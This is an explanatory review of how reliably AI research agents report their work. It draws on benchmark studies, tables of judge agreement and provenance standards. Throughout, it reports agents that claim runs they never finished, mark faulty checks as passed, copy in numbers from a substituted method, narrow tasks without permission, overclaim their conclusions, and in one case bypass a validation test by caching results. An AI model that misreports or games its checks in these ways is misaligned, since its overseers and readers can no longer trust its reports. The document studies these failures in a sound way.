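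Synthetic data are useful for testing the code. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that plants a known effect in synthetic data and checks whether the analysis finds it. The system also generates data with no effect, and data that break the method's assumptions, to see whether the analysis gives a warning. Passing these tests shows that the program works as intended, but evidence for a claim about the world still has to come from real data.

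Other runs contained numerical errors. When calculating a weather forecast's error, one agent divided by the number of latitudes in its grid, 121, instead of the number of longitudes, 240. The mistake came from an incomplete fix for an earlier error message. It inflated every result by a factor of √(240/121) ≈ 1.41, so the agent reported an error of 37.9 meters instead of about 26.9. Comparisons between forecasts were still correct because all the results were inflated equally, and the agent did not notice the mistake.

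Fei and colleagues counted 12,712 failures of 45 kinds across the 800 runs, or about 16 per run. The table lists some of the most common kinds and two that are relevant to the waveform case.

| Failure | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its own work but did not fix it | 82.5% |
| It overstated its findings or hid negative results | 78.1% |
| Its conclusion did not follow from its method | 77.5% |
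| Its code differed from the method it described | 72.1% |
| It validated a result in a circular way or relied on a shortcut | 69.0% |
| It got the right result for the wrong reason | 43.8% |

Engineering faults, such as unit errors and unstable calculations, made up only 7.9 percent of the failures. Stronger models had somewhat fewer failures. Claude Opus 4.8 had 1,396 in its 100 runs and Qwen3.7-Max had 1,818.

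These totals are probably too high, or at least hard to compare with other studies. The judge, an agent built on Claude Opus 5, normally had to list at least 28 problems per run, and if an automatic check rejected its report, the next version had to list at least five more. Even a careful run could therefore end up with a long list. On 50 runs that human experts also labeled, about 85 percent of the judge's findings agreed with theirs, so most of the problems seem real, though not necessarily serious.

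### Checks that can be built in

Software can prevent some of these faults before anyone reads the result. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose three kinds of check for Earth science data. First, a program scans the agent's code before it runs and rejects known mistakes, such as arithmetic across different calendars or an average that includes missing-value codes. Second, the agent must use library functions that keep track of units, calendars and land masks. Third, checks during the run test whether results stay within physical limits and whether quantities that should stay constant, such as the total amount of water, do so after a change of grid.

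A global average can be wrong and still fall within physical limits. On an ordinary grid of latitudes and longitudes, a cell at 60 degrees north has half the area of one at the equator, so the average must be weighted by area. Suppose the temperature at latitude φ is 30 − 60 · sin²φ degrees Celsius, which falls from 30 at the equator to −30 at the poles. The correct, area-weighted average is 10 degrees, while a plain average over evenly spaced latitudes is 0. Both are possible temperatures, so checking the value against physical limits would not catch the mistake, but a program that looks for missing weights in the code would.

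In the river basin test, restricting the same models to a set of validated tools raised the share of tasks they solved at the first attempt from about 5 to 82 percent. That result comes from only seven tasks, and someone had to build suitable tools first. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) reports that automatic mathematical checks cut silent failures in simulations from 42 to 1.5 percent in 134 test cases. One standard check of this kind repeats the calculation on a finer grid, where the error should shrink at a known rate.

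The agent must not be able to get around the checks. In *Discovery of Interpretable Surrogates via Agentic AI* (2026), agents looked for simple formulas that approximate simulations of gravitational waves. While making its program faster, one agent stored intermediate results for a particular validation set, which bypassed the intended test.

Checks of units, calendars or limits would not have caught the 184 missing eyes, because 5,794 is a plausible number of eyes. They also would not have caught the error in the waveform case, where the calculations were all correct and the error was in what the agent concluded from them.

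Kuznetsov and colleagues give a similar example from their own climate agents. To measure future warming, one agent took a climate model's future temperature F and subtracted R, a reconstruction of past temperature based on observations. It should have subtracted M, the same model's simulation of the past. The difference it computed was

F − R = (F − M) + (M − R)

where the first part is the warming and the second is the model's own bias. If the model runs 1.5 degrees too warm and predicts 2 degrees of warming, the agent reports 3.5. Both datasets were correct, with matching units and complete documentation, and the error came to light only in review. Kuznetsov and colleagues want every dataset to carry a label that states what kind of data it holds and what researchers may compare it with. Software could then reject this subtraction, but only if an expert had already thought of the mistake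 and written the rule.

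## Does an agent's paper describe the work it did?

Readers of the hospital study would learn about its faults only if the agent described its work accurately. An agent's paper can differ from the work in four ways. Suppose the hospital's agent writes that it also tested its model at a second hospital, where the model was right for 73 percent of patients. If the agent never ran this test, the claim is an invention. If it ran the test but took the 73 percent from the first hospital's validation set, the agent is misreporting. If the model did get 73 percent at the second hospital but the agent concludes that it will work in any hospital, the agent is overclaiming. The fourth way is omission, such as leaving out the other thirty-nine models.

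| Mismatch | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Invention | A complete log and set of files, with no run that could have produced the claim |
| Misreporting | A run that took place, but with different data, settings, code or results from those in the paper |
| Overclaiming | The paper itself, if the reader knows what such experiments can establish |
| Omission | A log, or a plan written beforehand, with relevant work that is missing from the paper |

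Invention is the hardest to prove, because a missing file may only mean the agent deleted it. None of the four requires intent to deceive. *SciCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of discrepancies between papers and their code, lists some ordinary causes in human research. One person may write the paper and another the code, or researchers may simplify the text for readability, or change the code and forget to update the paper.

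### Into the Unknown

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested how well agents' papers match the work the agents did. They collected 15 open research problems from ten scientists, nearly all of whom work or used to work at US national laboratories. Each problem follows up on a published or recent paper by one of these scientists, and as far as they know, nobody has published a solution. One problem is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails.

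Because these problems have no answer key, the scientists specified what a good follow-up paper had to achieve. Claude Opus 5 turned their criteria into task instructions and detailed checklists, and the scientists made 112 edits to these documents. The checklists cover three conditions. Integrity means the paper contains no invented or unverifiable claims. Completeness means the agent has delivered all the required text, code and records. Sufficiency means the results meet the scientist's own standard for success. Strict grading requires a paper to pass every item for a condition, and lenient grading requires at least 90 percent.

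The agents were told all of these conditions in advance, including the rule that every number in the paper must trace to a log entry. They also had the original paper, its code and data, internet access, powerful hardware and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the software restarted it and asked it to assess its own work, for up to five rounds. A judge built on GPT-6 Astra then graded each paper four times, and an item had to pass at least three of the four gradings.

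Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. Under strict grading, none of the 135 papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers passing integrity, strict | Papers passing integrity, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 |
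| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 |

Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete, and it also passed integrity. No paper met the scientist's standard for success.

The judge is the same model as the winning agent, which could have biased the ranking. However, Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with another company's model. It ranked the developers in the same order but passed twice as many papers. The scientists reviewed some of the papers, and the judge's verdicts matched all 41 of their assessments of whether a paper had met its scientific goal, but their reviews did not test the integrity verdicts.

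### What the integrity check found

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven types, and a paper can have several.

| Integrity failure | Papers, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper and the code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
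| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of the baseline method | 15 |
| The agent typed results into the code and presented them as computed | 2 |

The two most common types of problem are mainly misreporting. Agents rarely typed invented results into the code, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the unsupported numbers they checked were in the agent's files but came from the wrong place. Invented work was much more common, with half of all papers claiming work that the agent had not completed.

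The logs show how such a claim can arise. GLM-5.3 had to reproduce four reference results before studying how noise affects a quantum algorithm. While the first run was still in progress, the agent wrote in a file that it had completed all four runs and checked them against the original data. The first run then finished with a value far from the correct one.

In another project, GLM-5.3 calculated a variance inflation factor, which measures how much the overlap between predictors increases the uncertainty of an estimate. The agent's check included the correct formula, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one predictor's variation that the others explain. The agent marked the check as passed, but its program computed 1/R². If R² is 0.9, the correct factor is 10, a clear warning of overlap, but the program returns 1.1.

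The judge flagged misleading comparisons or conclusions in 16 percent of the papers. Fei and colleagues found overstated findings or hidden negative results in 78 percent of theirs, though their judge had to list at least 28 problems per run. The two groups used different tasks and definitions, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often agents overclaim.

### Three habits in the logs

Lee and colleagues examined 64 logs to find out why the papers fell short. Claude Opus 5 proposed examples of three bad habits, and three of the researchers checked every proposal. The logs they list come from seven of the nine agents, so the counts may not apply to the other two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which are among the best three.

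The most common habit was lenient self-checking, which appeared in 58 of the 64 logs. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two grid sizes, but its program for launching the experiments included only the larger size. The agent then wrote a second program to check that every experiment had finished, but this program took its list of experiments from the first. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent repeated this check in later reviews and never compared the list with its original plan.

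Claude Opus 4.8 declared a paper "verified end to end" after checking mostly for formatting errors and leftover placeholders. When it later read the finished text in full, it found nine substantive errors. One table listed only 17 of the 27 quantities the method used.

All six logs without lenient self-checking came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the only one of the seven audited agents to pass integrity on any paper. This fits the idea that weak checking causes integrity failures, but GPT-5.6 Sol may differ from the other agents in many ways.

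The second habit, found in 34 logs, was too little backtracking, where the agent noticed an unmet requirement and moved on. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new model of forces between atoms needed too much data and did worse than the old one on all three additional materials. It tried many improvements, then focused its paper on these results. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the task set a target, but a paper that accurately reports an unsuccessful method still matches the work done.

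In 21 logs, the agent narrowed the task without permission. For an image-processing problem that required 64 filters, GLM-5.3 estimated that the full set of runs would take 30 hours. Although it had no deadline, it used 16 filters and fewer, smaller images, then declared that the experiment had met all the criteria.

Claude Opus 4.8 combined all three habits in a project on quantum chips. It had to run a new method on four test problems with two chip layouts each, and it completed six of these eight runs. The other two, both on the same layout, needed the most computation. For these, it argued that the new method must give the same result as a simpler one, and it copied the simpler method's numbers. Its checking program covered only the other layout, but the agent marked all eight combinations as passed. The copied numbers may well be right, since the two methods agreed in the runs it completed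 on the layout with the two missing runs, and the agent explained the substitution in its notes. However, a reader who sees eight passes will assume that the agent completed all eight runs.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes four research attempts by a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, three of which failed. When training took too long, the system replaced a planned search method with a much simpler one. It also described degenerate results, such as an error of exactly zero, as a successful test of its hypothesis.

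Giving an agent more time does not seem to help. When Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent, papers from longer runs passed no more checklist items than papers from shorter ones.

### Conclusions that outran the experiments

Someone who has worked on the same question can spot overclaiming most easily. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore took the central question from each of two unpublished machine learning papers, gave it to an agent, and had an author of that paper review the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for graphics chips.

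One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits. The other was how to build an alarm that detects, without the correct answers, when a model for tabular data is becoming less accurate. The reviewers gave the papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

In the alarm study, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none was useful, and concluded that no such signal would be. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Nguyen knew from experience that these signals don't work, so the experiments were probably right and only the conclusion went too far. In the personality study, the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it, so a model that had only picked up the vocabulary would also score well.

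Both agents had received similar criticism before they finished. Each could send its draft to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and in fifteen rounds this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It objected, for instance, that six failed signals do not show that no signal can work. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but did not redesign the experiments. Such edits can make each sentence more accurate but leave the paper with little substance. David Africa, who reviewed the personality study, found the text so heavily hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done. A more lenient AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports.

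Kirgis and colleagues identify five causes of failure. The agents misjudged what a publishable paper requires, did not find creative solutions to flaws in their research design, and did not start over when an approach failed. They also managed their resources badly and lost track of instructions. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction in the 110 hours left before the original deadline. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

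Kirgis and colleagues also read the logs and code, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Helper agents had made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught each case because it had instructions to double-check their work. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check on all 15 papers in *Into the Unknown*, but that checklist covers any mismatch, whereas Kirgis and colleagues were looking for deception that makes a result more appealing. Nguyen noticed one possible mismatch in the alarm study. The main text and the appendix attribute the alarms to different tests, so at least one description may be wrong.

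Two cases can show that these failures happen, but not how often. If agents wrote acceptable papers half the time, both papers in a sample of two would fail a quarter of the time. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. No human researcher attempted either question under the same limits, and the original studies took months. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm study with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, though this agent used up its budget in just over two days. It also tested its method on data that had changed in the real world, which the first agent had mostly avoided.

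### Is the integrity rule too strict?

Under strict grading, one failed item fails the whole paper, so the 114 failures may make the work look worse than it is. In one project, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote in its notes that it had run every method ten times with different random seeds, but it had run one method, a fixed grid of measurements, only once. The statement is false, but the grid involves no randomness, so nine more runs would have given the same result.

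Small error rates add up over a long checklist, as they do over a long analysis. An agent that passes each of 20 independent items 90 percent of the time will pass all 20 in 12 percent of its papers.

Lenient grading answers part of this objection. It raises the number of papers that pass integrity from 21 to 31, with the largest gain for Claude Opus 5.5, which goes from 4 to 9. For this agent, the strict rule hides a lot of nearly sound work. Six other agents still have no passing papers, because they fail between a third and nearly half of all integrity items.

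The objection is more convincing for the finding that no paper met all three conditions. Of the 135 papers, 128 lacked some required file or record, such as a timestamped plan, which is weak evidence about whether their findings are true. At least one task also seems to have been impossible as written, because the reference data it required were missing and the rules did not allow the agent to generate a replacement. The scientists' targets may also be out of reach if the proposed method doesn't work.

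Human papers would also do badly under a strict rule. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study that used statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from other figures in the same paper. The study found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it examined, and statcheck detects only one kind of error. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) compares published bioinformatics papers with their code and reports an inconsistency ratio of 22.4 percent. The share of papers with at least one mismatch could be far higher. If every paper described ten steps, each with an independent 22.4 percent chance of not matching the code, about 92 percent of papers would have at least one mismatch.

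Lee and colleagues did not grade any human papers with their checklist, so their results cannot show that agents describe their work less accurately than people do. The human figures also don't cover claims of work that nobody did, which appeared in half of the agents' papers. Few human researchers keep a log complete enough to check for such claims.

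## How much more do checkers find with code and logs?

A checker who has an agent's log can compare the paper with it. Luo and colleagues, who had tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 for four faults, measured how much this helps using projects from the same two systems. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. A judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025, decided whether each project had the fault. It saw either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code, and it always had the task description and rules for detecting that fault. In the table, the first figure is for the paper alone and the second is for the paper with logs and code.

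| Fault | Accuracy | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% → 72.5% | 67% → 87% | 52% → 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% → 80.0% | 47% → 83% | 56% → 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% → 73.5% | 42% → 76% | 44% → 29% |
| Selection on the test set | 53.5% → 70.0% | 32% → 67% | 25% → 27% |
| All four | 51.4% → 74.0% | 47.0% → 78.3% | 44.3% → 30.0% |

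With only the paper, the judge flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones, so it did about as well as chance. Logs and code helped most with leakage, which is visible in the code. For selection on the test set, they doubled the share of faults the judge found but did not reduce false alarms. Even with both, the judge flagged 42 percent of the projects with suitable benchmarks, perhaps because the right difficulty for a benchmark is partly a matter of opinion.

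Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four improvements. That cannot be right for benchmark choice, where the judge went from 115 to 145 correct answers out of 200. This increase gives a p-value of about 0.002, so it is still very unlikely to be luck.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work and Luo and colleagues had to plant them. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, then edited the logs to match. They do not mention changing the papers. If they left the papers alone, a judge given only the paper could only guess, and the poor result for leakage was a consequence of the experiment's design. Real leakage often inflates the reported score, which gives a reader a hint. The planted fault was also crude. A subtler one, such as a column recorded a day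 too late, would be harder to find.

The judge always received the logs and code together, so the results do not show which helped more. It was also told which fault to look for. If a journal asked it about all four faults in every paper, and its mistakes were independent, a sound paper would avoid a false alarm with probability 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73 ≈ 0.23. The judge would therefore wrongly flag about 77 percent of sound papers for at least one fault.

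### What a flag is worth

An editor who receives a flagged paper needs to know how likely it is to be faulty. This depends on the detection rate d, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate b, which is the share of all papers that are faulty:

share of flagged papers that are faulty = d·b / (d·b + f·(1 − b))

The table applies this formula to 1,000 papers, with a detection rate of 78 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent.

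| Faulty papers in 1,000 | Faulty papers flagged | Sound papers flagged | Faulty share of flagged papers | Faulty share of unflagged papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78 | 270 | 22% | 3% |
| 500 | 390 | 150 | 72% | 24% |
| 840 | 655 | 48 | 93% | 62% |

The middle row matches the experiment, where half the projects were faulty. If one paper in ten is faulty, more than three quarters of the flags are false. The judge can still save work, because a reviewer who reads only the 348 flagged papers can catch up to 78 of the 100 faulty ones. But an editor who rejects every flagged paper will reject 270 sound ones.

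The last row uses the share of papers that failed the strict integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, though that check covers different faults. At that rate, a flag is almost always right but adds little, because an editor could have guessed that the paper was faulty without the judge. Trusting the papers that the judge does not flag is dangerous, because most of those are faulty too.

When faults are rare, reducing false alarms helps far more than finding more faults. If one paper in ten were faulty, and a judge caught every fault but kept its 30 percent false-alarm rate, 27 percent of its flags would be correct. If it still caught only 78 percent of faults but cut its false-alarm rate to 1 percent, about 90 percent of its flags would be correct.

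Newer auditors may already raise fewer false alarms. The Agent4Sci auditors flagged none of the 40 runs they rechecked, while a judge with a 30 percent false-alarm rate would have flagged about twelve if the runs were sound. They also caught all five gamed pilot runs, but this is weaker evidence of progress, because a judge that finds 78 percent of faults would catch all five 29 percent of the time.

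Nobody knows how common faults are in agents' papers in general, and any estimate depends on how serious a fault has to be to count. *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts, charts the results of a search for counterexamples in 656 preprints from before August 2026. About 6 percent had a major error, meaning that a central claim needed reworking. Another 30 percent had an error with a simple repair, and 28 percent had a gap in the literal wording although the intent was clear. The share of faulty preprints is therefore 6 percent or 64 percent, depending on the definition. In *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025), a checker built on GPT-5 flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per published AI paper. At that rate, a checker finding a mistake in a paper is almost no evidence about whether to believe its main result.

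Checking can also lower the base rate of errors. Proofs and Prompts reports that many mathematicians now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them, and that only 2 of 137 preprints from August and September 2026 had a major error. Two cases are too few to prove that drafts have improved. But if authors remove most faults themselves, a larger share of the flags at a journal will be false. At the sample's base rate of about 1.5 percent, only about 4 percent of flags from a judge like the one in the table would be right.

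### 872 alleged errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced on X that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. He described indexing about 150,000 papers and auditing 50,000. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), by a computer scientist who works with astronomers, examines how the project did its checking.

Most of the papers (50,269) went through a shallow screening for signs such as plagiarized text, leftover chatbot phrases, retractions and forgotten "to do" notes. This screening found very little wrong. The 872 alleged major errors come from a detailed check of only 659 papers (the 200 most cited and 459 added later), which is 1.3 per paper. Dividing 872 by 50,000 would wrongly suggest fewer than two per hundred papers.

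Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to look at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first concerned a 2015 study of how the chemical composition of galaxies changes over time. According to the study, its simulations match observations, but Claude objected that the match relies on mixing different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, so he didn't consider it an error. He found Claude's proposed correction barely readable, and it relied on a calibration that astronomers generally avoid. Torrey had no obvious reason to protect the study, since Handmer's project lists one of Torrey's own papers among those that criticize the study's claim.

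Durrett concludes that many of the 872 errors are Claude's own, and that experts had to spend their time correcting an AI that was supposed to correct them. The example supports the second conclusion well, because it takes a specialist to see why the objection fails, and at an hour per claim the whole list would take 22 working weeks. The first conclusion is less certain, because Torrey looked at only a few claims and did not choose them at random. Some of the others may be real errors. Specialists could check a random sample of 50 to estimate the share of real errors to within about 14 percentage points, in far less time than checking all 872 would take.

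A smaller project in mathematics went much better. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found that the proof of a theorem described certain functions incorrectly. Five flags are too few to show high accuracy, since a checker whose flags are right only 60 percent of the time would get all five right in 8 percent of such trials. The conditions were also favorable. Castillo-Ramirez chose papers in familiar areas and verified each flag before writing about it, and it is easier to settle whether a step in a proof is faulty than whether a simulation matches observations closely enough.

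Agents' papers fall between these cases. Checkers can use a log to settle whether an agent ran ten seeds or nine, much as they can settle a point in a proof by calculation, but they can't use it to settle whether the agent's conclusion is too generous.

### A second judge

Two judges with the same evidence can also disagree. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 papers from *Into the Unknown*, using the same instructions and checklists as the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra might have favored its own papers or those of other OpenAI agents. Claude Opus 5.5 could also be biased, because it comes from Anthropic and is the model behind one of the agents.

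GPT-6 Astra passed 6 of the 30 papers on integrity. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12, including 5 of those 6. The next table shows the average share of integrity items that each judge marked as failed.

| Developer of the agent | Papers | Failed by GPT-6 Astra | Failed by Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Developers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

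OpenAI's agents came first by a wide margin even with a rival company's model as the judge, so favoritism by GPT-6 Astra is unlikely to be the main reason for their lead. But the order of the three groups doesn't establish the order of the nine agents, because each agent had only three or four papers in the sample.

Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra toward every group. In percentage points, the difference was largest for Anthropic's agents, which could mean that Claude favored them or that GPT-6 Astra was too hard on them. But OpenAI's agents had so few failures that their failure rate could not have fallen by more than 3.5 points. In relative terms, failures fell by 63 percent for OpenAI, 51 percent for Anthropic and 13 percent for the open-weight models, which does not look like favoritism toward Anthropic. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference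 in leniency between the groups, but their sample is too small to rule one out. The two judges also ran in different software with different access to files, so even a clear difference might have had nothing to do with who made the model.

The difference in overall strictness is better supported, although the doubling of passes rests on few papers. The judges disagreed on eight papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 was the one that passed seven of them. If the judges were equally strict, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7 percent of the time. The individual checklist items give stronger evidence. The share of items that Claude Opus 5.5 failed per paper was 5.4 percentage points lower on average (p = 0.014).

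The judges agreed on 81 percent of the integrity items, but they would agree on about 70 percent by chance because both pass most items. Each judge was far more consistent with itself, giving the same verdict on at least 93 percent of items when it graded a paper again. *Into the Unknown* had one judge grade every paper four times, which removes little of the uncertainty because repeated grading doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too strict.

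### People reading logs

The two judges disagreed on 438 item verdicts, which Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not resolve. Only people who inspect those items could say which judge was right. Luo and colleagues tested only a language model, so their experiment does not show how much logs would help a human reviewer.

The closest evidence on people comes from a different part of the study by Alfaqeeh and colleagues. One annotator checked 256 numbers from agents' papers, using a program that listed the three most likely sources in the agent's result files for each number. A second annotator checked 48 of the same numbers and agreed on 45, after the first had corrected four labels that broke the written rules. Even with the likely sources listed, the first annotator changed five of 20 labels when relabeling the numbers without seeing the earlier answers.

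Neither study compares human reviewers who have the logs with reviewers who have only the paper, or records how long the checking takes. The independent evaluators of the first AI Scientist spent hours on its code and logs, but they examined only one early system, and without planted faults they could not measure how much they missed. A useful trial would give reviewers papers with known faults, provide logs for a random half of the papers, and count the faults found, the false accusations and the hours spent.

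The time matters because a decisive fact can be easy to miss in a log. One of the climate agents run by Kuznetsov and colleagues lost access to a high-resolution version of a model partway through an analysis, used a different version instead, and logged the change correctly. The substitution altered what the whole set of simulations represented, but a reviewer would have had to find that log entry and know enough about climate models to see why it mattered.

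## How can a number be traced to the run that produced it?

A log lists events in the order they happened, but a reader of the hospital paper starts from a number, 74 percent accuracy, and has to work backward to the run that produced it. Provenance is the recorded history that makes this possible. The usual vocabulary for describing it comes from *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

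### Entities, activities and agents

PROV has three core types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a dataset or a trained model. An activity takes place over time and uses or produces entities, as when a program trains a model. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organization or running software, so in PROV both the AI agent and the hospital that commissioned the study are agents.

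| PROV relation | Example from the hospital study |
|---|---|
| Used | The scoring run read the test set. |
| WasGeneratedBy | The scoring run wrote the results file. |
| WasDerivedFrom | The test set comes from the full table of stays. |
| WasAssociatedWith | The AI agent launched the scoring run. |
| WasAttributedTo | The AI agent wrote the paper. |
| ActedOnBehalfOf | The AI agent worked for the hospital. |

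A program can read a file that has no effect on its output, so PROV records derivation separately from use. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. Likewise, if a script opens both the validation set and the test set and writes a single accuracy of 74 percent, a list of the files it read and wrote cannot show which set that number came from.

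### The chain behind 74 percent

To trace the 74 percent, a checker needs seven links.

| Link | What to record | A mistake this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | A checksum, which is a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does | The hospital corrected the table after the run |
| Split | The list of patients in each set | The same patient is in two sets |
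| Code commit | The saved version of the code that ran | The agent edited the script afterward |
| Seed | The value that the run used | The agent reported the luckiest of ten seeds |
| Run | An identifier, the settings and the start time | The score belongs to an earlier model |
| Output file | The file and the field that holds 0.740 | The field holds the validation accuracy |
| Table cell | A link from the cell in the paper to that field | The agent copied the number from the wrong row |

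The links are only useful together, since a seed, for instance, fixes the random choices only for a particular program. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that compared a new search method with a saved baseline on 24 problems. The agent's parallel program crashed, and the replacement used one stream of random numbers for all the problems, whereas the baseline had a separate stream for each. The agent correctly reported using the same seed, but the random draws were different. In a second attempt with an added review step, the agent noticed this and restored the separate streams. The new method's average result was then 28.6, compared with 30.6 in the first attempt and 42.6 for the baseline (lower is better). The new method beat the baseline in both attempts, but the matching seeds did not establish that.

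### What existing tools record

Ordinary software already records most of the chain connecting a number to the run that produced it. Workflow managers such as Snakemake run the steps of an analysis in order and track the dependencies between them. Containers package a program with the exact versions of the libraries it needs. Version control systems such as Git keep every saved version of the code, and experiment trackers such as MLflow store the settings and scores of each run.

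RO-Crate is a format for packaging research files in a folder with a description that both people and programs can read. *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate* (Leo, Crusoe and colleagues, 2023) extended it to cover the inputs, code, outputs and history of a run, and six workflow managers adopted the extension. It records the plan separately from what happened, so a checker could see that the plan was to split by patient but the run was set to split by stay. The simplest of its three levels of detail suits agents well, because it needs no formal workflow and covers commands run one at a time. If the output of one command is the input of the next, the record connects them.

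The last link, from the output file to the table cell, is usually missing. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that an experiment tracker can identify the run that produced a score, but not the sentence in the paper that relies on that score. Researchers can record this link in file names or commit messages, but each laboratory does so in its own way, so a reviewer cannot search for it with a standard tool.

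### What an agent adds

In a fixed workflow, the code determines the order of the steps. An agent chooses each step as it goes, so the record also has to include the reason for each choice. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, lists the minimum to record: the model version, its input, the rule or threshold for the decision, and the branch that followed.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to include prompts, responses, tool calls and the model's name and settings, all linked to the ordinary steps of the workflow. In its example, an agent using GPT-4o chooses how a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory prints each layer. Each decision influences the next, so one bad answer can spoil many layers. An engineer can use the record to trace a faulty layer back to a prompt. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the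 simulation was still under development in 2025, so the example shows that such a record is feasible but not how many errors it would catch.

Yin and colleagues would go further and give every important claim in a paper its own entry. Suppose a draft reports an accuracy of 87.4 percent. The software extracts this claim and links it to the relevant row of the results. A checking program finds 84.7 there and adds a failed check to the record. A reviewer can then list all the failed claims without reading thousands of model calls. Nobody may overwrite an entry, so if the agent corrects the number, the old claim and the failed check remain. The record also includes candidates that the agent rejected, so it would include the hospital's thirty-nine unreported models.

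Such an entry has to separate what influenced a claim from what supports it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that a false item in an agent's memory can cause a decision without supporting any claim. They surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do, 26 of them benchmarks or datasets, and found no benchmark that tests the complete chain. The proposal by Yin and colleagues is also only a design so far, with no measurements of whether it helps reviewers.

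A simpler approach is to limit what the agent can change. In *Harness-Driven Agentic Operation of Optical Pooled Screen Analysis*, Di Bernardo, Peterson and colleagues (2026) let Claude Code run an established program for analyzing microscope images of genetically altered cells. Each analysis uses a fixed version of the program. The agent can tune the settings but must not edit the program's code or lower the quality thresholds during a run. The software stores every setting with its source, such as the researcher, a default or the agent's inspection of the data. In two analyses with 212 settings each, the agent had to ask the researcher about 6 settings in one and 9 in the other.

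Across five old datasets, the agent's runs assigned 4 to 39 percent more cells to a single gene than the original manual analyses. Di Bernardo and colleagues stress that this measures the number of assignments, not their accuracy. They also report that runs failed mainly when the agent lost track of what it had finished, so they moved the checks for completed work into scripts. This approach suits laboratories with an established analysis, but an agent that has to invent its own method cannot work with fixed code.

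### Real numbers in the wrong place

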